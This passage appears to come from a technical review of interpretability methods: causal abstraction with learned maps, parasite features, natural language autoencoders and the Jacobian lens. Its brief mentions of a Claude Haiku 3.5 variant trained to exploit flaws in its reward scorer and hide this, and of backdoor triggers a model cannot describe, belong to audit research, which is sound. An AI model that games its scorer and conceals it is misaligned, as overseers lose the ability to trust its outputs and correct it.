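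The neurons have values −0.34 and 0.94 for the base (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for the source (1, 1). Copying the first input from source to base should make the answer true. But copying the first neuron gives 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to only 1.54, so the answer stays false. Rotating the layer back by 20 degrees makes its coordinates equal to the two inputs again. Copying the first coordinate and then undoing this rotation gives 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, so the answer becomes true.

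Here the right rotation is known. Distributed alignment search, the method Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it from examples. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the layer's activations for the base and the source, $R$ a rotation, and $P$ an operation that keeps a chosen number of coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The activations after copying are

$$h' = h_b + R^{\top} P R\,(h_s - h_b).$$

Training adjusts $R$ to make the network's answers from $h'$ match the algorithm's as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher chooses the layer and the number of coordinates, although a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number of coordinates along with $R$.

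Geiger and colleagues tested the method on networks that had learned the two-pairs task perfectly, with random vectors as items. These are the accuracies for the first hidden layer:

| Hypothesised variables | Best learned rotation | Best search over groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| "Left" and "right" | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| "Left" only | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| The identity of the first item | 0.52 | 0.50 |

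The rotation finds variables that a search over neurons misses. The scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the pairs used to train the rotation, but the failure on the third row shows that this training does not guarantee a high score.

A perfect score doesn't prove that the network has computed the hypothesised variable. In a second experiment, a finetuned BERT model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, where the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A subspace for "the first word implies the second" scored 1.00. But it could be split into separate parts for the two words, and one part scored 0.97 to 0.98 when tested as a representation of a word's identity. Copying both words also copies the relation between them, so the subspace could score 1.00 even if the network had not yet computed that relation. The subspace for "left" in the equality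 network passed this check, since a search inside it for the first item's identity scored about 0.5.

### Any network, any algorithm

A rotation can find a variable only if the network stores it in a linear subspace. Feucht and colleagues contrast such features with circles, which encode information in the angle, and "onions", which encode it in the vector's magnitude. In 2024, Csordás and colleagues found onions in small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols. The direction of a vector gives the symbol, and its order of magnitude gives the symbol's position. If a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie on the same line, so no rotation can separate them.

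The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation, so the obvious remedy is to allow curved maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this makes the test empty. If the map can be any function that has an inverse, every algorithm for a task matches every network that satisfies five assumptions:

1. One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with texts or digital images.
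2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that produces it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order of layers, to give each of the algorithm's variables a place.
5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second, which sounds the most demanding, almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that language models have the same property. The third can fail in theory, because some models can't produce every word in their vocabulary, but this seems rare in practice.

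In rough outline, every input has its own activation vector, so the map can give each vector a code containing the variable's value and a unique tag for the input. Copying the variable from another run can then create a code that belongs to no real input. The map can translate that code into any unused activation vector, and the third assumption guarantees that there is one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The map works like a lookup table that already contains the right answers, and the network only has to turn the chosen vector into an output.

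Geiger, Harding and Icard give a much smaller example of a map that creates a variable. Their circuit computes "left" and, separately, the final answer straight from all four items. It never uses "right" as a step, but "right" is true exactly when "left" and the answer agree, so a map can define it that way. Setting "left" to false while keeping "right" true then means changing both "left" and the answer to false, which gives the same output as the two-step algorithm. The map's rule isn't linear, so a rotation wouldn't find "right". *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that agreement under interventions doesn't establish where each variable is represented.

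### Perfect scores on random networks

The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained nonlinear maps, using small invertible networks, and compared them with rotations.

On the two-pairs task, rotations worked well in early layers but much less well in the third. One would conclude that the network holds "left" and "right" early on and then merges them into an answer. With a curved map, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, so this difference disappeared. The most complex map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights. (None of the maps found the identity of the first item, probably because even the curved ones were too small.)

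They then studied Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The correct continuation is "Juana". The hypothesised variable records whether the repeated name is the first or second of the pair, and the algorithm answers with the other name.

Curved maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on models of every size with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes that the network can do the task and these models can't. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's own and was nearly perfect only on the fully trained model.

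The results on random networks are the most damaging, because nobody would say that an untrained network implements this algorithm. The map must have produced the match. It did not simply memorise its training examples, since the scores come from sentences held out from its training.

The non-linear representation dilemma is that a researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables the network uses, but allowing powerful maps means they will find variables it doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a level of complexity between the two.

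### Keeping the map linear

The most common reply is to use only rotations or other linear maps. This assumes that the network stores each variable in a linear subspace. One reason to expect this is that each layer starts by taking weighted sums of its input, so later layers can easily use information in a linear subspace.

As of August 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model with a variable that only a nonlinear map could isolate. The circular representations in language models are not exceptions, because a rotation can isolate the whole plane that contains the circle. But most searches have used linear maps, so they were unlikely to find a variable that needs a nonlinear one.

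Linear maps can also find variables that don't exist. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a rule that no English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine ones take "are". Suppose a layer has one coordinate for gender (−1 for "the man", 1 for "the woman") and another for number, and the model outputs "are" whenever number is above 0. Both subjects are singular, so number is −1 for each. Gender has no effect on the model's choice of verb.

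We can also describe the layer with two new coordinates, $u = \text{gender} + \text{number}$ and $v = \text{gender}$. This map is linear and invertible, since $\text{number} = u - v$. For "the woman", $u$ is 0. Copying that value into the run for "the man", where $v$ is −1, makes number equal to 1, and the model outputs "are". Copying in the other direction makes number equal to −3, and the model outputs "is". The nonexistent rule passes the test whenever the two subjects differ in gender.

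No rotation can do this here, because the best one moves number only from −1 to 0. If the gender coordinate took the values −2 and 2, a 45-degree rotation would move number to 1, and the trick would work again. Sutter and colleagues prove general versions for both kinds of map. The proofs require one direction that separates the inputs, another that controls the output, and enough distance between the two groups of inputs.

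They found such features in real models with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. One concerns the carried 1 in two-digit addition, a variable that researchers had considered plausible. Llama-3.1-8B correctly adds 27 and 64 to get 91. Copying "no carry" from the run for 18 plus 11 should change the answer to 81, and the learned map often produced this kind of change. But removing its two-dimensional subspace lowered the model's accuracy on sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1%. The model hardly needs the subspace to add, although other parts might have made up for the loss.

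A better check is to plot where the inputs lie in the subspace and which outputs each region produces. For real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects each lie in the region that produces verbs of the same number. For the false features, the line separating the inputs was perpendicular to the line separating the outputs.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines the problem of interventions creating activations that the network never produces on its own. Checking for such activations may not be enough. In the toy example, the altered state is masculine and plural, which is where "the men" would naturally be, so the check could miss it.

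### Requiring new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They grant that a network implements an algorithm under any map, because the map lets someone control the network's output. But they argue that some of these claims explain little. A good explanation should predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried. If a child solves the two-pairs task with shapes and faces by computing "left" and "right", we would expect the child to solve it with arrows too.

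Some of the curved maps fail this requirement. The map for the Juana task worked on new sentences with familiar names, but it did badly when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing.

There is also evidence that variables found by intervention help predict whether a model will answer correctly. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of doing this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. One checks whether the key variables are present on the new input, and the other predicts from their values. On inputs unlike the original ones, both did better than methods based on features chosen without regard to cause and effect. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, that work used only linear maps, so it supports careful use of the method more than it supports curved maps that happen to generalise.

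The requirement assumes that the network encodes a variable in the same way on old and new inputs. If the network has one mechanism for common names and another for rare ones, a correct account of the first will fail on the second. Researchers also have to decide which new inputs belong to the same task. A map can also generalise without being right. The false gender rule worked on sentences kept out of training, as expected, since gender and number probably have much the same directions in new sentences as in the training sentences.

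### Charging for complexity

A third option is to allow curved maps but penalise their complexity. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about probing classifiers. A powerful probe can learn the property itself, so its success is weak evidence about the network. Proposed remedies, none of which settled the argument, include subtracting the probe's score on a meaningless control task, reporting accuracy at several levels of probe complexity, and measuring how short a description of the property the probe allows.

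In the Pythia experiment, reporting scores for several levels of map complexity is more useful than reporting a single score. An eight-layer map scores nearly 100% both before and after training, so its score isn't evidence of what the model learned. One- and two-layer maps reach a perfect score only later in training, which suggests that training makes the variable easier to extract. The linear results fit the same pattern, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may learn part of the task.

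The assumption here is that variables a network really uses are simple to extract, but this depends on how simplicity is measured. An onion representation, which stores information in a vector's length, is hard to extract with a rotation but easy to extract with a map that can read that length.

Scoring by accuracy alone favours more powerful maps. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe a contest to locate variables in language models, scored by whether the model's behaviour changed as expected after each intervention. One team made significant gains with low-dimensional and non-linear maps. These maps could be finding variables that rotations miss, or they could be computing more of the variable themselves. Training the same maps on copies of the models with random weights would help to distinguish these explanations.

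## Translating hidden activations into words

To explain a layer through neurons, sets, frequencies, directions or subspaces, a researcher first chooses a kind of unit and then has to work out what each one means. Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 skip this choice and translate a layer's whole activation vector at one token into words. One produces a short text and the other a ranked list of words.

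The resulting text is much easier to read than a list of neurons, but there is reason to doubt it. In the previous section, a small nonlinear map was enough to find an algorithm in a network with random weights. The map from activations to text can be an entire language model, which is far more powerful.

### An autoencoder with a text in the middle

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two models:

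1. The verbalizer is a copy of the model under study. Its prompt asks it to describe a vector and contains a placeholder, which the researchers replace with the activation. It then writes four or five short passages.
2. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer under study. It reads only the verbalizer's text, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original vector.

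Training minimises the average squared error of the round trip,

$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is the activation scaled to length 1, $z$ is the text and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, $1 - \mathcal L/\mathbb E\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2$, where $\bar h$ is the average activation.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because a word, unlike a number, can't change by a tiny amount. It writes several texts for the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that lead to smaller reconstruction errors.

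Nothing in the loss requires the verbalizer's text to make sense, and in some early runs it became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer then learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. After the warm start, the reconstructions typically explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations, and the main training raised this to 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models. A penalty for drifting too far from the warm start helps keep the text readable.

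The verbalizer first learns from guesses made by another model, Claude, which receives only the snippets, not the activations. The main training then corrects these guesses only where doing so improves the reconstruction.

### Editing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the texts to test whether they describe something the model uses. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit several times at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

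The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor, took the difference between the two resulting vectors and added a scaled version of it to the model's activation at the line break. When the scaling factor was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked about half the time, and some of the completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

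This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into a vector that affects the model. It is weaker evidence that the verbalizer correctly identified a plan, because adding a "mouse" vector at that point might produce a mouse rhyme regardless of the original text.

A second experiment avoids part of this problem. When a system prompt rewarded even numbers and the user asked for an odd one, Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text produced more odd answers than adding a random vector did, although the edit didn't name any number. The researchers conclude that the text captured a belief of the model, though the behaviour was fragile and they apparently couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that the model's internal state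 affects its choice, but point out that a representation of the instructions, or a bias towards certain outputs, would respond to the edit in the same way.

The most convincing case comes from debugging, where the verbalizer's texts led researchers to something they could check without the autoencoder. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The texts mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained an obvious cue. The researchers then suspected the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

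### Invented details

Many of the verbalizer's claims are false. Its description of a passage about Korean historical records included a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims recurring at several nearby tokens were more reliable. They advise reading the verbalizer's descriptions for themes and checking anything important by other means.

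The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though false claims shouldn't help the reconstructor. Deleting a true claim raised the reconstructor's error more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

Šekrst and Geld explain why the training signal is weak. The reconstructor only needs a text that identifies the activation, and such a text can still be wrong about what the activation does. In their example, a text contains two claims, that a state fires on words like "sorry" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to locate the vector, the second can be false without making the reconstruction worse.

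*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how much specific claims matter in a released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B. The autoencoder's texts scored 0.84 for reconstruction, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto replaced specific claims with false ones, one at a time, but only about 2% of the 1,517 replacements noticeably lowered the score. Paraphrasing a text hardly affected its score, while masking its content words ruined it, so the score depends on the text's gist.

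The 2% is a lower bound. In a related check, the reconstructor recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the main test misses real cases at the same rate, the true figure would be only about 7%. According to Dingeto, most of the missing specifics aren't in the activation, so the verbalizer is filling them in rather than misreading them.

In August 2026, other researchers tested how much the texts depend on the warm start. They trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, one with ordinary summaries and one with summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. Claude then judged the claims in the verbalizers' texts.

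| Starting summaries | Variance explained after the warm start | Variance explained at the end | True claims after the warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders reached almost the same reconstruction score, but one made about eleven times as many true claims as the other. Even the ordinary one became less accurate during the main training. Training does remove text that reveals nothing about the activation. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, it disappeared within 100 steps. But a false summary can still be informative if it varies with the input.

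A simpler explanation for the similar scores may be that much of each score comes from naming the current word, which can be read directly from the snippet. Even Claude's false summaries usually quoted the snippet's last word correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the last paragraph of each summary, which covers the end of the snippet, still reached 0.67.

These results come from a small, fairly old model and a small training set. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate: 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details fit the text. But it explained only 61% of the variance, less than either of the small autoencoders, so a reconstruction score is a poor guide to whether the texts an autoencoder writes are true.

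### The input or the model?

Even if the text generated from an activation is true, it may only describe the prompt, which the researcher already has. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025; presented at the ICML conference in 2026) defines privileged information as information that can be obtained only by looking inside the model. Li and colleagues tested two methods older than natural language autoencoders. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model while it processes another prompt, and requires no extra training. Latent interpretation tuning, or LIT, finetunes a model to answer questions about activations. Researchers call such models activation oracles.

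Earlier work tested these methods on facts such as a country's currency. Li and colleagues put the same questions to a Llama model given the original text but no activations. It got 64% right on average, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes got 38%. They also trained a model to rebuild the prompt from the activations, then used the rebuilt prompt to answer the questions. This matched LIT's 79% on currencies but did worse on some other questions. A verbalizer could therefore pass these tests by recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge.

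The next experiment separates what the two models know. Li and colleagues finetuned the model under study on biographies of people who don't exist, then used a verbalizer to read six facts about each person, such as their favourite food, from that model's activations. The table gives averages over the six facts.

| Made-up people | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts fit what the name suggests | 15% | 23% | 33% |
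| Facts shuffled between people | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Names and facts both invented | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invented, and the verbalizer learned them too | – | 35% | 24% |
| Invented, and only the verbalizer learned them | – | 37% | 27% |

The scores fall sharply in the second row, where the verbalizer can't guess from the name. Patchscopes' scores are inflated because it gets one try for each layer of the verbalizer and any correct answer counts. In the last two rows, the methods did about as well when the model under study had never learned the facts as when it had. The facts in the last row can't have come from that model's activations, so the verbalizer must have supplied them.

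Li and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters and didn't test natural language autoencoders. In these, the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study, so the two share the same knowledge, but it is still unclear whether the verbalizer's text describes what the activation contained or what the model knows in general.

In one of the method's best results, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. AI agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause of this behavior without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But the verbalizer was a copy of the same altered model, so it had learned about the flaws from the same documents. This doesn't matter for an audit, because the agents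 still found the cause, though it makes the result weaker evidence that the information was in the activations.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides the best evidence that a verbalizer's texts add something to the input. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate when it read the verbalizer's texts than when it read the document. If the texts only described the document, they shouldn't be more useful than the document itself.

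The warm start may explain some of the advantage, though, since it trained the verbalizer to comment on style and genre. A fairer baseline would be a copy of Qwen that is finetuned on the same summaries and reads the document directly. Given only the document, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than either version of Qwen, so a more capable model could find the information there.

Bazzani and Mossing's other test is closer to what an explanation should do. They gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen got the last one wrong, a judge used the verbalizer's text to decide whether the mark had caused the error. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suspect that activations contain little information about what a model would have done with a different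 prompt.

Attempts to reduce false claims were more successful. Rewarding true claims in a short final phase of training made the texts substantially more accurate, but rewarding them throughout training made the texts vague.

Asking direct questions doesn't avoid the problem. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into activation oracles, small changes in wording changed the scores by up to 10%. Questions also give the oracle material for a made-up answer. For example, asking whether a model believes it is being tested suggests an answer.

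### How the Jacobian lens works

The second method, the Jacobian lens, doesn't need a second language model. An earlier section described how researchers use it to read what a single neuron adds, but it can also read a whole activation vector. The idea is to change the activation slightly and measure how the final layer changes, at that token and at later ones. For small changes, a matrix called the Jacobian describes this effect. Gurnee and colleagues average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

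$$J_\ell = \mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

To read an activation $h_\ell$, it is multiplied by $J_\ell$, normalised, and then multiplied by $W_U$, the matrix the model uses to turn its final layer into one logit per token. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout.

The averaging removes much of what is specific to one prompt. Suppose the same small change raises the score for "spider" by 0.8, 1.2 and 1.0 on three prompts, and the score for "eight" by 1.5, 0 and 0, because only the first prompt asks about legs. The averages are 1.0 and 0.5, so "spider" comes out on top. (The numbers are invented.)

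An older method, the logit lens, skips the matrix $J_\ell$ and treats every layer as if it were the last. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares the two methods on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, using a prompt about "the animal that spins webs". The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. Readouts from the Jacobian lens are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model.

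The lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, more than the residual stream has coordinates, so combining enough directions could produce almost any vector. Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few at a time, usually no more than 25, and call the part of an activation that such a combination captures its J-space component. This component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. The share depends on the limit they chose, but most of an activation lies outside the readout.

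### Swapping and removing the words

This small part has a large effect on some tasks. When Gurnee and colleagues asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

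Swapping the intermediate step ("spider") took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer ("8"). This suggests that the model was using the step to compute the answer, rather than that the "spider" direction worked only because it already contained some of the answer.

The researchers also found directions for the unspoken steps without using the lens, then split each direction into its J-space component and the rest. Swapping the J-space component gave the expected answer on 61% of trials. Swapping the rest, which held most of the variance, gave it on 28%. This fell to 6% when the researchers kept the J-space component from changing in response. These results are good evidence that the lens identifies something distinctive about how the model uses these concepts.

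Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, as it should if many parts of the model use the same representation. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the normal swap succeeded on only 76 of 192 trials, and it did especially badly on numbers.

To remove the J-space component, the researchers deleted the ten strongest word directions at every token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. The strongest version of this deletion reduced accuracy on questions with an unspoken step to nearly zero, but hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions or judging whether a text was positive. Performance on maths problems fell less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

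In another experiment, researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with "French" while it read a Spanish passage. Asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The model must also represent the language in some way that the swap didn't change.

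### Outside reviews

Anthropic invited experts in neuroscience, philosophy and interpretability to comment. Much of the debate has been about consciousness, because Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to a global workspace, a hypothetical shared store in the brain whose contents are available for speech and reasoning. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) take the comparison seriously and call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* objects that the J-space is an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. The debate matters little for interpretability, because researchers can test whether "spider" is a step towards "eight" without settling whether anything is conscious.

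One invited reviewer, an interpretability researcher, found the swaps convincing. The reviewer's team built its own lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 prompts and reproduced several of the results. But the reviewer expects the lens to miss some concepts and falsely detect others, and thinks it is better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. Some swaps and removals are also hard to interpret, because changing a word's direction can simply change how likely the model is to say that word.

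### Representations without a word

The lens can return only single tokens, so what it can show depends partly on the model's vocabulary. The reviewer's team noticed that Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" often appeared in Qwen's readouts for ambiguous sentences. Weakening the corresponding directions seemed to make the model worse at working out the context. A model with a mainly English vocabulary might have the same representation but no single token for it, and then the lens would miss it or show only fragments.

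A natural language autoencoder is less limited, because it can describe something in a phrase. In principle, it could write out the rule for the neuron with frequency 42 in the modular addition network. But the warm start teaches the verbalizer to write about genre, grammar and likely next words. It would have to learn to write such rules during the main training, which rewards any wording the reconstructor can decode.

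A verbalizer could omit a representation that has no name, or give it a misleading one. In Li and colleagues' experiment with invented facts, the verbalizer had never seen words that the model under study had learned, and it scored zero. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on synthetic stories and found that they developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false wording that a separately trained reconstructor couldn't decode. The autoencoders for Claude show little sign of such codes, since paraphrasing their texts or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction. But such codes would probably be most useful for representations that have no name.

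A text may get a high reconstruction score even if it omits something important. For example, the J-space component holds at most 10% of the variance but has a large effect on the model's reasoning. In principle, a text could leave it out completely and still explain 90% of the variance.

A model can also use information in a form that a word readout misses, even when there is a word for it. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model passages with lines of a fixed width. When the model continued a passage, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't affect the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer. Information that has no word could guide a model in the same way without appearing in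 the readout.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a similar concern about backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently. A model may be unable to describe its trigger even when other methods can detect it. The researchers say this hasn't hindered their audits so far, but if the texts had left something out, auditors who relied on them might not have noticed.

One could test whether a verbalizer can describe a representation that has no name, such as a wave used to compute modular addition, by applying it to a model known to contain one. If someone could use the verbalizer's texts to predict the activations on new inputs, the texts would have captured the representation.
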